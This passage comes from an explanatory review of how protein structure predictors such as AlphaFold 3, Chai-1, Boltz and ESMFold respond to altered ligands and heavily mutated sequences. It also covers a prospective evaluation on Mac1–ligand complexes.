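A prediction that changes when a molecule is altered isn't necessarily more physically realistic. When Masters and colleagues added one methyl group (four atoms) to a glucose molecule, Chai-1 placed the glucose outside its binding site. They counted this as the expected response, but in their simulation the glucose stayed bound 81 percent of the time. Adding a second methyl group reduced this to 6 percent. Boltz-1 made the opposite error and kept even the fully altered glucose close to its original position.

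Masters and colleagues suspect that the alignment is a major cause. Replacing 11 residues hardly affects which related proteins a database search finds, so most of the network's input stays the same. AlphaFold 2 also depends heavily on this input. Its accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and in earlier experiments, optimizing its alignments improved the predicted structure but turned the alignments into nonsense.

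### Mutated chains and new ligands

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, altered whole proteins instead of binding sites. They replaced 5 to 70 percent of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing the most disruptive substitutes they could. With 40 percent replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold for single chains on average. Its predictions also barely changed when they mutated 15 proteins known to switch between two folds, even though the mutations targeted the regions responsible for the switch.

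ESMFold's predictions changed much sooner, mostly between 20 and 40 percent. ESMFold has residue frames and AlphaFold 3 doesn't, but ESMFold also works without an alignment, so the comparison doesn't show that geometry caused the difference. Feldman and colleagues consider several possible causes, including the alignment, the training objective and the shortage of unstable proteins in the training data. They didn't measure the real structures of the altered proteins, so ESMFold's new shapes may be just as wrong.

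This matters for protein design because programs such as BindCraft send gradients backwards through a structure predictor to improve a sequence. Feldman and colleagues argue that these gradients carry no meaningful signal if the prediction doesn't respond to the sequence. Their results suggest a milder conclusion. AlphaFold 3's confidence fell as they replaced more residues, and with 20 percent replaced, about half of the predicted contacts between chains no longer matched the original prediction. The gradient may therefore be informative about how two proteins fit together but much less informative about whether either protein would fold.

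The strongest results in favour of the newer models come from ligands that were not in their training data. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with 489 unpublished laboratory structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 percent of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, and Boltz-2 placed 53 percent. DOCK3.7, a conventional program that fits ligands into a fixed protein structure using approximate physics, placed 40 percent. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on ligands unlike any in its training data as on more similar ones.

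However, the protein itself was not new to the models, since up to 326 of the team's other Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cutoffs. The models did poorly when a ligand changed the protein's shape. In 20 of the laboratory structures, a loop next to the binding site had opened by about 8 ångströms. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings, though it still often placed the ligand correctly.
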